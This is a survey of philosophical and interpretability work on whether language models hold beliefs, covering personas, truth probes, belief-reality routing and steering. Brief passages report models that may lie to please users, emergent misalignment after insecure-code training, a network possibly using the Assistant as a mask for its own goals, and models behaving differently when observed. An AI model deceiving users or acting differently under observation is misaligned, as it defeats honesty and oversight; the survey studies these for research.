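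They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in how someone phrases a question can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its answers as means to a single goal. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different people different things to achieve it. Its inconsistency would then be evidence that it lies rather than that it lacks beliefs.

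Both replies have problems. We test whether someone believes something partly by asking in different ways, and if each new prompt creates a new agent, inconsistency between prompts could never count against a belief. The reply about lying needs independent evidence of what the model believes, or we could use it to explain away any pattern of answers. Representationalists can hope to find that evidence in the activations, and Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have the easier task because researchers can inspect everything a network computes. But a representation that guides the output under one phrasing and not under another may not have the role of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed conditions for deciding whether a representation has that role.

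### Carrying information and aiming at truth

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model could carry information, and let us learn from it, without believing anything. The paper's examples are a dictionary, which contains information we can learn from but knows nothing, and snow, which doesn't know which animals have crossed it even though a tracker can tell from the prints.

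They also argue that even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and a state that is not held to this standard is not a belief.

In the first stage of training, developers train a model only to predict how text continues. The model may represent the world to do this, but Hofweber and colleagues say that the standard for this representation is how well it helps with prediction. If a simple but false picture of the world produced better predictions, the model would be doing what it was supposed to do by using it. They conclude that models at this stage generally have no beliefs. Developers can change this by rewarding truthful answers in later training, connecting the model to the world through a camera, or choosing training text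 that is true. Truth can then become a standard for the model's states, which makes them beliefs.

This argument makes belief depend on history, because Hofweber and colleagues say it matters whether developers chose the training text because it was true or the text merely happened to be true. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same text in the same order, but one chose the text for its accuracy and the other because it was cheap. The networks would have the same weights and activations, so no probe could distinguish them, yet only one might have beliefs. Some philosophers accept consequences like this because they think a thing's function, such as a heart's, depends on where it came from. But anyone who accepts this consequence must also accept that a researcher cannot identify a belief from activations alone.

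Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. They ask it "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, giving as(p), and of all those that amount to no, giving ds(p). The model's credence, or degree of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If replies meaning yes have a total probability of 60 per cent, those meaning no have 20 per cent and the rest are evasive, the credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. A rough version uses only the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no", so a researcher can calculate it from the output of one forward pass.

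If a model aims at truth, its credences should be coherent. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. We can measure its inaccuracy by subtracting each credence from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false, squaring the results and adding them. This gives 0.40 if it rains and 0.80 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have scored 0.32 and 0.72, so they are closer to the truth whether or not it rains. A model that aims at truth would therefore be irrational to have the first pair, while one that only predicts text might be reproducing the contradictions in its training data.

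The measure captures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. They exclude models that can lie, because such a model might answer yes to a claim it believes is false.

### Implicit beliefs about words

Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can give a model beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models have even the modest beliefs that people need to use words. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she might mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think that what she means depends on her intentions and her beliefs about the word. These beliefs can be implicit, so she may be unable to state them. Having them implicitly means roughly that she has two concepts, one for each meaning of "bat", and that one of them leads her to say the word.

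One of their arguments is that a model has nothing corresponding to Sita's two concepts, because the token for "bat" has the same vector whichever meaning is intended. The vector is the same only when it enters the first layer. By the later layers, the vector for "bat" after "cricket" differs from the one after "vampire", so the model does distinguish the two uses, though it may still not mean anything by "bat".

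Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from training is stronger. They argue that because developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has must be about which tokens tend to follow which. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the trains go, but on their view a model remembers only sequences of tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein would reply that representing the world may be the best way to predict text about it, as representing the board apparently was for Othello-GPT. The training objective therefore doesn't settle what a model's states represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast Sita with a model whose next token depends partly on chance, so that it may give true directions once and false ones the next time. But the random choice comes after the forward pass, so it bears more on how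 the model's states connect to its words than on the states themselves.

Even if models have such states, Stich would not call them beliefs, because Sita's implicit beliefs about what words mean resemble the stored grammar in his example. Whether a model has implicit beliefs about "bat" is therefore a separate question from whether it believes that a bat is stuck in the window.

### How philosophers of AI use "subpersonal"

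In a footnote, Hattiangadi and Schoubye use "sub-personal" for states that are inaccessible to consciousness, such as neurological processes, as distinct from states that a person is conscious of but can't put into words. They also quote Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who argue that a model's words can refer to things because it learned them from a community that uses them to refer. A student who has read only one false statement about the mathematician Peano can still talk about him, and Mandelkern and Linzen think a model could too. They say that if this requires an intention to use the name as others do, the intention must be "sub-personal", because many speakers couldn't describe it if asked. They therefore apply the term to a state that a person can't report, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply it only to states that a person could never be conscious of.

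Yetman uses the word for a kind of representation. His standard examples are an animal's map of its surroundings and the analysis of a sentence's grammar, which he contrasts with conscious perceptions and "person-level" attitudes. He says a state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can use that information to behave reliably, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He doesn't require the system to be able to report the state, or the state to combine with other beliefs. Something like the visual system's record of displacement, which Stich thought was clearly not a belief, could therefore meet his conditions.

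Gottlieb and colleagues use "subpersonal" for inferences that belong to a component and "person-level" for transitions that belong to the language model itself. They acknowledge that "the model" could mean GPT-5 in general or one of its many running instances, and they hope their argument doesn't depend on which.

### Thinking by association

*How LLMs Might Think*, by Gottlieb and colleagues, responds to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that language models don't think. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a thinker must be rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct. They argue that a model's premises would be about patterns of words, and that such premises don't support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that someone who makes bad inferences is still making inferences, and therefore thinking. But they suspect that models make no inferences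 at all, and that if models think, they do so only by association, as when "salt" makes you think of pepper.

They distinguish the two by how we can change them. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, and vomit. The smell will make you feel sick even after you learn that someone had poisoned that plate. You can weaken an association by repeatedly encountering one thing without the other (extinction) or by pairing it with an opposite reward or punishment (counterconditioning), but not by considering reasons. If only these two methods can directly change a transition between two thoughts, it is probably associative.

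Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training works in these ways. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it is then trained on enough ordinary text in which other words follow "sleep", it will stop doing so, which they count as extinction. If human raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model will stop producing them, which they count as counterconditioning. Changing the temperature also changes what a model writes, but they compare this to attaching electrodes to someone's brain, from which we can't learn how her thoughts were connected beforehand.

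If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and a user replies that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the user has given the model a reason to change its answer, and it probably will. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that the model can't be responding to a reason, because acting for a reason requires believing it, and a model's beliefs would be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

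This seems to assume that only standing beliefs are relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar objection, based on Grace Helton's view that you can't believe something if you can't revise it. They suggest that a model has unchanging representations in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations, and that the occurrent ones change in response to evidence during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count occurrent judgements as thoughts. If the model can judge, during the conversation, that Baltimore isn't in Texas, they need to explain why that judgement can't lead it to a new conclusion. People also respond to reasons within seconds, and whether they do so rationally doesn't seem to depend on whether the information ends up in long-term memory. Whether a model makes inferences therefore depends largely on where its beliefs are.

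### The pass, the conversation, the persona and the network

So far, we have treated "the model" as the person without much explanation. A single forward pass is the least likely candidate. It could contain an occurrent belief, but it ends after scoring the candidates for one token, so it can't answer a question and then defend the answer or find out that the answer was wrong. The network, meaning the weights, lasts much longer, but it may be running thousands of conversations at once, playing a patient tutor in one, a villain in another and a chess opponent in a third. Anyone looking for one set of beliefs behind all this behaviour would face the problem of instability in its most severe form.

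In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether models have real beliefs and speaks instead of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind. He then asks what has the quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists Chalmers's candidates as the model itself, the hardware running it, a "virtual instance" of the model, and a "thread", which connects the different pieces of hardware that handle a conversation one after another. Chalmers prefers one of the candidates closer to the conversation.

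The hardware is a poor candidate for the speaker because one machine may serve many users, and one user's conversation may move between machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the alternative to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but you can put a book in it today and find it there tomorrow, so it would be odd to deny that the cart exists. Chalmers thinks that we talk to something similar, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin's point about the key-value cache supports him, because the links they count connect tokens within a conversation, not across conversations. Congdon thinks that asking where the speaker is physically located is fruitless. That may be true of the hardware, but whether we identify the speaker with a conversation or a network affects which of a model's inconsistencies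 we should count as contradictions.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offer the persona as a further candidate for what holds beliefs. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they compare a language model to an author. To predict how a story will continue, the model has to represent what the characters believe and want, and it learns to do this for a huge range of real and fictional people. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly interact with that character. The researchers think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the author but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel.

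Marks and colleagues support this with cases where narrow training has broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code when users haven't asked for it may also start saying that they want to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of character each behavior suggests. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is only being helpful. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found an activation pattern in GPT-4o that became stronger after such training and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how badly the model behaved.

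These findings suggest that personas correspond to something in the network, but not that a persona has beliefs. People can sensibly discuss what Sherlock Holmes believed, although nobody ever had those beliefs. Unlike Holmes, the Assistant answers real questions and can change real files, which will matter to an interpretationist. A representationalist would want to know whether the state that represents the Assistant's belief functions as a belief or only as an author's note about what a character thinks.

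Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network might have goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it might run the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, without wanting anything. They are also unsure whether the network treats a reasoning trace as the Assistant's thinking or as a calculation that helps it work out what the Assistant will say. If the persona counts as the person in the personal/subpersonal distinction, the first kind of trace presents the Assistant's thoughts and belongs to the personal level. The second kind is subpersonal because it is part of the machinery that produces the Assistant, even though it is written in English.

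### A model that plays a flat-earther

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and it writes "The Earth is flat." A probe that a researcher trained on other sentences marks this one as false. What the model believes depends on which of the four candidates we mean.

In the standard procedure, the forward pass that produces "flat" receives a text that ends with "The Earth is". The network first receives the complete sentence in the next pass, which processes "flat". So the probe may mark the statement as false in a later pass than the one that completed it. A representationalist could say that the later pass contains an occurrent belief that the statement is false. She would need to show that the state does more than correlate with falsehood, since in this conversation the model goes on arguing that the Earth is flat. The measure that Hofweber and colleagues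 propose would give the opposite result. If the researcher asked "Is it the case that the Earth is flat?" and the model, still in character, gave "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and "no" 5 per cent, its credence that the Earth is flat would be about 95 per cent. Hofweber and colleagues exclude models that lie, and they would presumably need to exclude models that are acting too.

If the conversation takes the place of the person, we can interpret the reply together with the request. The most natural interpretation is that the speaker believes the Earth is round and is pretending, like an actor. We could test this by having the user interrupt the game to ask for help booking a real flight from Sydney to Santiago. On the usual flat-earth map these cities are on opposite sides of the disc, so the flight should take far longer than it does. If the model's answer is about twelve hours, it is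 relying on a round Earth. If its answer is two days, and it keeps giving such advice after the user ends the game, it becomes hard to defend the claim that it is only pretending. The probe's result would support one of these interpretations, but an interpretationist would go by the advice if the two conflicted.

At least two personas may be involved, the flat-earther and the Assistant. The flat-earther, as a character, believes that the Earth is flat. If the Assistant is playing the flat-earther, the Assistant believes that it is round. But the network might instead produce the flat-earther directly, with no Assistant present to disagree. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and intend the character to be wrong, or may be making the mistake herself. The probe's result fits the first explanation,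 since the network has information that conflicts with what the character says. But the result doesn't show whether that information belongs to the Assistant or only to the author.

The network's weights store both the shape of the Earth and what flat-earthers tend to say, and the role-play changes neither. Shanahan would allow that the network encodes knowledge about the Earth but would not call this a belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it has only learned which words tend to appear near "the Earth is flat", perhaps including "myth" and "debunked". Hofweber and colleagues would say that whether the network has a belief here depends on whether its developers trained it to be truthful.

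None of the four has to hold contradictory beliefs. The words express the flat-earther's opinion, and the activation belongs to whatever is producing the flat-earther. With a human actor, we know whose belief matters because the person who speaks the lines also has a life offstage. With a language model, anyone keeping the log of attitudes that Chalmers has proposed would have to decide whose attitudes to record before knowing whether to include the belief that the Earth is flat.

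## Classifiers trained to read truth from activations

Researchers looking for beliefs in a language model's activations have mostly trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones. The flat-earth example assumed such a probe, but whether the probe's output is evidence of a belief depends on how researchers build it and what else it might respond to.

### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with a list of statements labelled true or false. She runs each one through the model and records the activations at one layer for the last word, such as "round" in "The earth is round", because no earlier position can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives these activations and, during training, the labels, but never the words.

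A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b))).

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·a is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. When w·a + b is 0, the probability is 50 per cent. Large positive totals give probabilities near 100 per cent, and large negative totals give probabilities near zero.

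A layer in a real model produces thousands of activations per word, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use just two in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* to illustrate the method. Suppose the activations are 2 and −1 after "The earth is round", and −1 and 1 after "The earth is flat". With weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the totals are 2 and −1.5, so the probe gives the statements 88 and 18 per cent probabilities of being true.

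Training improves the probe's weights a little at a time and leaves the language model unchanged. In a simple version, the program subtracts the probe's probability from the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false), multiplies the difference by each activation, and adds the result to that activation's weight. For "The earth is round", the difference is 0.12, so the weights become 1.74 and 0.38. The constant rises by 0.12, and the probability for this statement goes up to 94 per cent.

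If we plot each statement as a point, with one axis per activation, the probe's weights define a direction, which researchers call a "truth direction" in the model. The further a point lies in that direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

A probe with thousands of weights can also succeed by finding accidental patterns. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* by retraining the probes on randomly shuffled labels. The probes' original success would have meant little if they had still done well, but they performed at chance.

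### Early claims and the problem of negation

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They trained probes on the activations of Meta's OPT 6.7b for five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes were small neural networks with several layers, which can find more complicated patterns than linear probes can. The probes did fairly well on the sixth topic, which suggested that they had found something more general than facts about animals or cities.

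Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). A probe trained on human labels may learn what people consider true, and nobody can label statements whose truth is unknown. Burns and colleagues instead paired each statement with its negation and looked for a probe whose outputs fit together as probabilities should. If p is the output for the statement and q the output for its negation, their method, contrast-consistent search, minimises

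(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when p and q add to 1. The second is small only when p or q is close to zero, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 score 0.25.

A probe can get a perfect score without detecting truth. It could give 1 to every false statement and 0 to every true one. It could also detect whether most people would agree with a statement, provided they would always agree with exactly one statement in each pair. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein's diagnosis of such methods is that too many structures other than belief are coherent.

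Levinstein and Herrmann had tested both methods in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes using a larger model, LLaMA 30b. A probe on layer 56 of 60 classified 82 per cent of scientific facts correctly without having trained on that topic. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probe was right only 37 per cent of the time, worse than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They then trained new probes on all the original topics, including the unnegated scientific facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 57 per cent.

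On the negated statements, the probe scored below chance but above the roughly 18 per cent expected of a probe that ignored the word "not". It was as if the probe responded partly to whether the sun and the earth were in the expected relation and only partly to whether the whole sentence was true. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training statements.

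### Two directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to the question with carefully chosen sets of simple statements. One of their methods finds a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark argue that large enough models represent truth and falsity along a line, and that a direction found with one set of statements also works on others.

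Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation of the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions that matter. Along the general one, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, which they call polarity-sensitive, the sides swap when the statement is negated. Roughly, a statement's activations differ from the average for its kind by

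τg + τpd,

where g is the general direction and d the polarity-sensitive one. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one.

Suppose that g adds one unit to the first activation and d adds two units to the second. On ordinary statements, the second activation separates true from false more widely than the first, so a probe trained only on those statements might compute the first activation plus twice the second. The table compares this total with the first activation alone. A positive number means "true".

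| Statement | Activations | Trained on ordinary statements | First activation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earth orbits the sun | 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| The sun orbits the earth | −1, −2 | −5 | −1 |
| The sun doesn't orbit the earth | 1, −2 | −3 | 1 |
| The earth doesn't orbit the sun | −1, 2 | 3 | −1 |

The probe gets every ordinary statement right and every negated one wrong. Real activations are much messier, but the example shows how accuracy could fall below chance even if the model distinguishes true negations from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's result would then be evidence against the probe rather than the model.

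*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this improved kind of classifier, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, was 94 per cent accurate on a test set of clear truths and lies. In later layers, the information was either gone or harder to separate with a straight line. The overview infers that a model may still have determined which statements are true when it gives a wrong answer. "Determined" goes further than the evidence, since the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model used this information.

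### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein think probing went wrong because researchers had not settled what they were looking for. An economist can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money, but researchers can inspect and change everything it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a state. Their reason for looking inside the model is practical. It was stronger in 2024, when models did little besides answer questions, than it is now that agents carry out long tasks.

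They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should be right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right. A model can have false beliefs about obscure chemists, but if its supposed beliefs about the capital of France are usually false, we have probably misread them.
- **Coherence.** Its contents should fit together. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
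- **Uniformity.** One way of decoding the state should work across subjects. If a researcher needs one probe for geography and another for chemistry, she may have found two unrelated features.
- **Use.** The model should actually rely on the state in producing its output.

The four conditions explain why the early methods disappointed. Azaria and Mitchell selected probes for accuracy, but many other properties correlate with truth in a tidy set of statements. Burns and colleagues selected for coherence, which many things besides belief have. If a candidate did well on all four conditions, it would be much harder to explain it as something other than belief.

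Uniformity is the most questionable requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein have a reason to prefer a state that a single probe can read, because they want one that both plays the role of belief in the model and helps people understand it. But if a model stored its beliefs about chess and its beliefs about history in different formats, and used both sensibly, the difference would inconvenience researchers without giving them an obvious reason to deny that the model had both kinds of belief. Nobody knows whether human brains would meet this requirement either.

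Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the conditions directly. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the output of individual attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own weighted average of earlier words. Large models did well on accuracy. Moving the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across topics, which met the uniformity condition. Coherence was only moderate. They found the results for attention heads especially encouraging and conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only a state with roughly the causal role of a belief.

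The result for coherence matters more than "moderate" suggests, because beliefs differ from other accurate, useful states largely in how they fit together. The result for use also needs care, because a state can affect the output without doing what a belief would do. *Functional Emotion Without Character*, which applies the four conditions to emotions, draws a similar distinction between a state that merely affects the output and one that affects it as an emotion would, for example by altering attention and memory together. Pushing activations towards "true" can make a model more likely to agree with a sentence, but a belief should also change what the model recommends, infers and warns against.

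Claims about single heads also call for caution. Researchers often assign a head a role when removing it damages some behaviour, its activations encode the relevant information, and restoring them repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), Quirke asked whether the same activations could carry the computation into a different prompt. As the title indicates, heads can pass the usual tests and fail this one. Such a head may contribute to an answer without containing what researchers name it after.

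### Anna's belief about the cup

A model may represent someone else's belief. Bortoletto and colleagues used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. If Noor didn't notice, she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. They trained one set of probes to predict whether a sentence about the pitcher matched Noor's belief, and another to predict whether it matched the facts of the story. Across 12 models, the facts were usually readable from the first layers, whereas Noor's belief only became readable in the middle ones. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt also made her belief harder to read.

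*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) earlier reported similar probes, and found attention heads in Mistral-7B from which the probes could predict either point of view with more than 75 per cent accuracy. The "self" in its title is misleading, because the probes for that point of view predict what an all-knowing observer of the story would believe. This doesn't show that the model believes it, just as a reader who knows that Noor's pitcher contains almond milk doesn't believe the pitcher is real.

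Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated how a model keeps the two points of view apart. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models then completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Models with about three billion parameters were unreliable at related tasks, while those with seven billion could do them. The main experiments used open models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

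The researchers looked for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the colour. They copied only the part of the activations along those directions from a run in which the answer was "red" into one in which it was "blue". If the answer changed to "red", they had found where the colour was stored, which they call the value slot. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief were 87 to 95 per cent as effective at changing answers about reality. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking it as something Anna believes.

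The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. To find it, they took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, such as a green hat, and copied them into a question about the cup's real colour. The answer changed to the colour Anna believed the cup was, never to green, so the activations carried something like "answer according to the belief", without a specific colour. A separate router did the same for reality. Removing the belief router's directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about belief from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router's directions reduced correct answers about reality from 100 per cent to 2.

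Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on one Qwen model's activations at the colour word, and it classified the word as describing Anna's belief or reality with perfect accuracy. But the value slot at that word did not distinguish the two, and changing the answer from one to the other required an intervention at the end of the question. The probe alone could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the model separates belief from reality at the colour word.

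Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states is a belief. Their results give no reason to think the model believes the cup is blue, since only Anna thinks so. They also don't show that the model believes the cup is red, since there is no cup and "in reality" is just another phrase in the text. The model could handle the story's facts the same way it handles Anna's mistake, by tracking what the text attributes to whom.

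The same doubt applies to the Assistant, since a model could represent the Assistant's opinions just as it represents Anna's. The truth probes partly avoid this problem, because their statements are about the actual world and usually have no speaker. But a model that continues a factual sentence may be representing what would appear in a reliable encyclopaedia.

### Belief and acceptance

Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge can bear ten tonnes but plans her deliveries as if it could bear only five, because a mistake would be disastrous. Friedman and Duede, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, say that she accepts the lower figure without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, occur on any subject and be fairly coherent, so it could do well on most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. But her belief should follow the evidence and stay the same from one task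 to the next, while what she accepts depends on what is at stake, so she would answer ten tonnes in a quiz, where a mistake would do no harm.

Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are too coarse to tell the two apart. A probe shows that activations correlate with the labels in a set of sentences, and these sentences usually come without stakes or a task. They add that researchers choose the labels. If someone labelled the same sentences by whether they were "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts", most of the labels would stay the same, and a probe might do equally well. They also doubt that two directions for truth resemble anything in human belief, particularly if the model seldom uses one of them. That objection seems weaker, because human beliefs may depend on unfamiliar machinery, and a theory of belief needn't require the machinery to be simple.

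Friedman and Duede propose starting with behaviour instead. They follow an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who discuss fish that sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's responses by applying signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals resemble those of other fish, and that prey produce narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Similarly, Friedman and Duede want researchers to observe what a language model does while they vary its instructions and training, the kind of request, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it has. Researchers would then use the patterns they find to decide which internal mechanisms to look for.

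*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives their worry some support. It found that models rarely take back a wrong answer unprompted, even when they can recognise the error in a separate conversation. A probe trained on unrelated statements predicted when they would take an answer back, which happened only when the probe classified the answer as incorrect at the time. But the probe's readings often disagreed with what the model appeared to know, judging by its answers to simple factual questions. A state that changes so much with the setting is more like the engineer's working assumption than a settled belief. It could also be an occurrent judgement that differs from a standing belief, as when someone blurts out a wrong date that she would correct on reflection.

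A defender of probes can reply that researchers could use them to test for acceptance. For instance, a researcher could give a model documents saying that a bridge can bear ten tonnes and ask it to plan deliveries, telling it in some cases to assume a five-tonne limit. If the plan changed but a truth probe's output for "The bridge can bear ten tonnes" stayed high, the probe would be reading something other than the assumption behind the plan. If the researcher then added a survey showing that the bridge had rusted, the output should fall. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that designing suitable data for probes would be a research task in itself, so their objection applies more strongly to existing studies than to probing in general.

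Behaviour alone can also mislead us. If the engineer told us only her delivery plans, we might think she believed the limit was five. Friedman and Duede vary the context to avoid this problem, but they note that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. Researchers would then have good reason to look at the activations too, and some use probes to look for deception itself. Friedman and Duede don't reject such work, but they think it can't provide most of the explanation. That is reasonable if the reason for varying the context also applies to internal measurements.

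### Truth probes and subdoxastic states

High accuracy in a truth probe can't show that it has found a belief at the personal level, because Stich's subdoxastic states also carry information. Neuroscientists could presumably train a classifier to decode the displacement in a Julesz stereogram from activity in a viewer's visual system, though she need not have any belief about the displacement. Evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects doesn't help, since the viewer's visual system also uses the displacement to compute depth.

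The other two conditions separate the cases more clearly. The visual system's record concerns only displacement, whereas a truth direction that works for anteaters, cities and the freezing point of water covers many subjects. It therefore resembles Stich's examples less than a single-topic detector would. But covering many subjects doesn't require inferential integration. A spelling checker, for example, handles words on every subject without drawing any conclusions from them. Even if a probe classifies thousands of sentences correctly, one at a time, that doesn't show whether the states it reads combine with one another.

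Researchers could use probes to look for integration. In the nut-allergy example, the probe's output for "Marzipan is safe for this user" should fall once the input indicates the allergy, whether the user mentions it herself, uploads a doctor's letter, or describes what happened when she ate a cashew. The output should fall only if the model also has the information that marzipan contains almonds.

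Even if a probe succeeds, the states it reads might only record a result that the model computed by some other route, without affecting the output. To rule this out, a researcher would have to alter those states and check whether the output changes.

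## Experiments that alter activations

Researchers alter activations in two main ways. In steering, they add a vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs. In activation replacement, or patching, they overwrite part of the activations with values recorded from another input, as Steele and colleagues did with the colour of Anna's cup. The prompt stays the same in both cases, so any systematic change in the output comes from the altered activations.

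Researchers can find a steering vector by subtracting one average of a layer's activations from another. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) over cheerful prompts and (1, 2) over gloomy ones. The difference, d = (2, −1), points from gloomy to cheerful. To steer the model, researchers replace the layer's activations v with v + m·d, where m sets the strength. If v is (1, 1) and m is 0.5, the new activations are (2, 0.5), and the model should write something more cheerful.

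Unlike a probe, an intervention tests whether the network uses a state. Almost any large disturbance will change the output, often into nonsense, so the better evidence is a change that fits what the state supposedly represents.

### Tracing a computation through features

A researcher has to find a state before altering it. Individual neurons are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's perceptron layers using units called features. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

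Each feature receives input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated perceptron output at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations a_ℓ and the imitated output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the difference between ŷ and the real output, with a penalty for activating many features. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

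Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the features for all of the original model's perceptrons. In a test on a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for half of the prompts. To study a single prompt more closely, the researchers build a local version, which reuses the attention weights from the original model's run and adds back, as "error nodes", whatever the features failed to reproduce. Its output on that prompt matches the original's exactly, but only because of the error nodes.

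In the local version, one feature contributes to another in proportion to its activation. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and the weight from it to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

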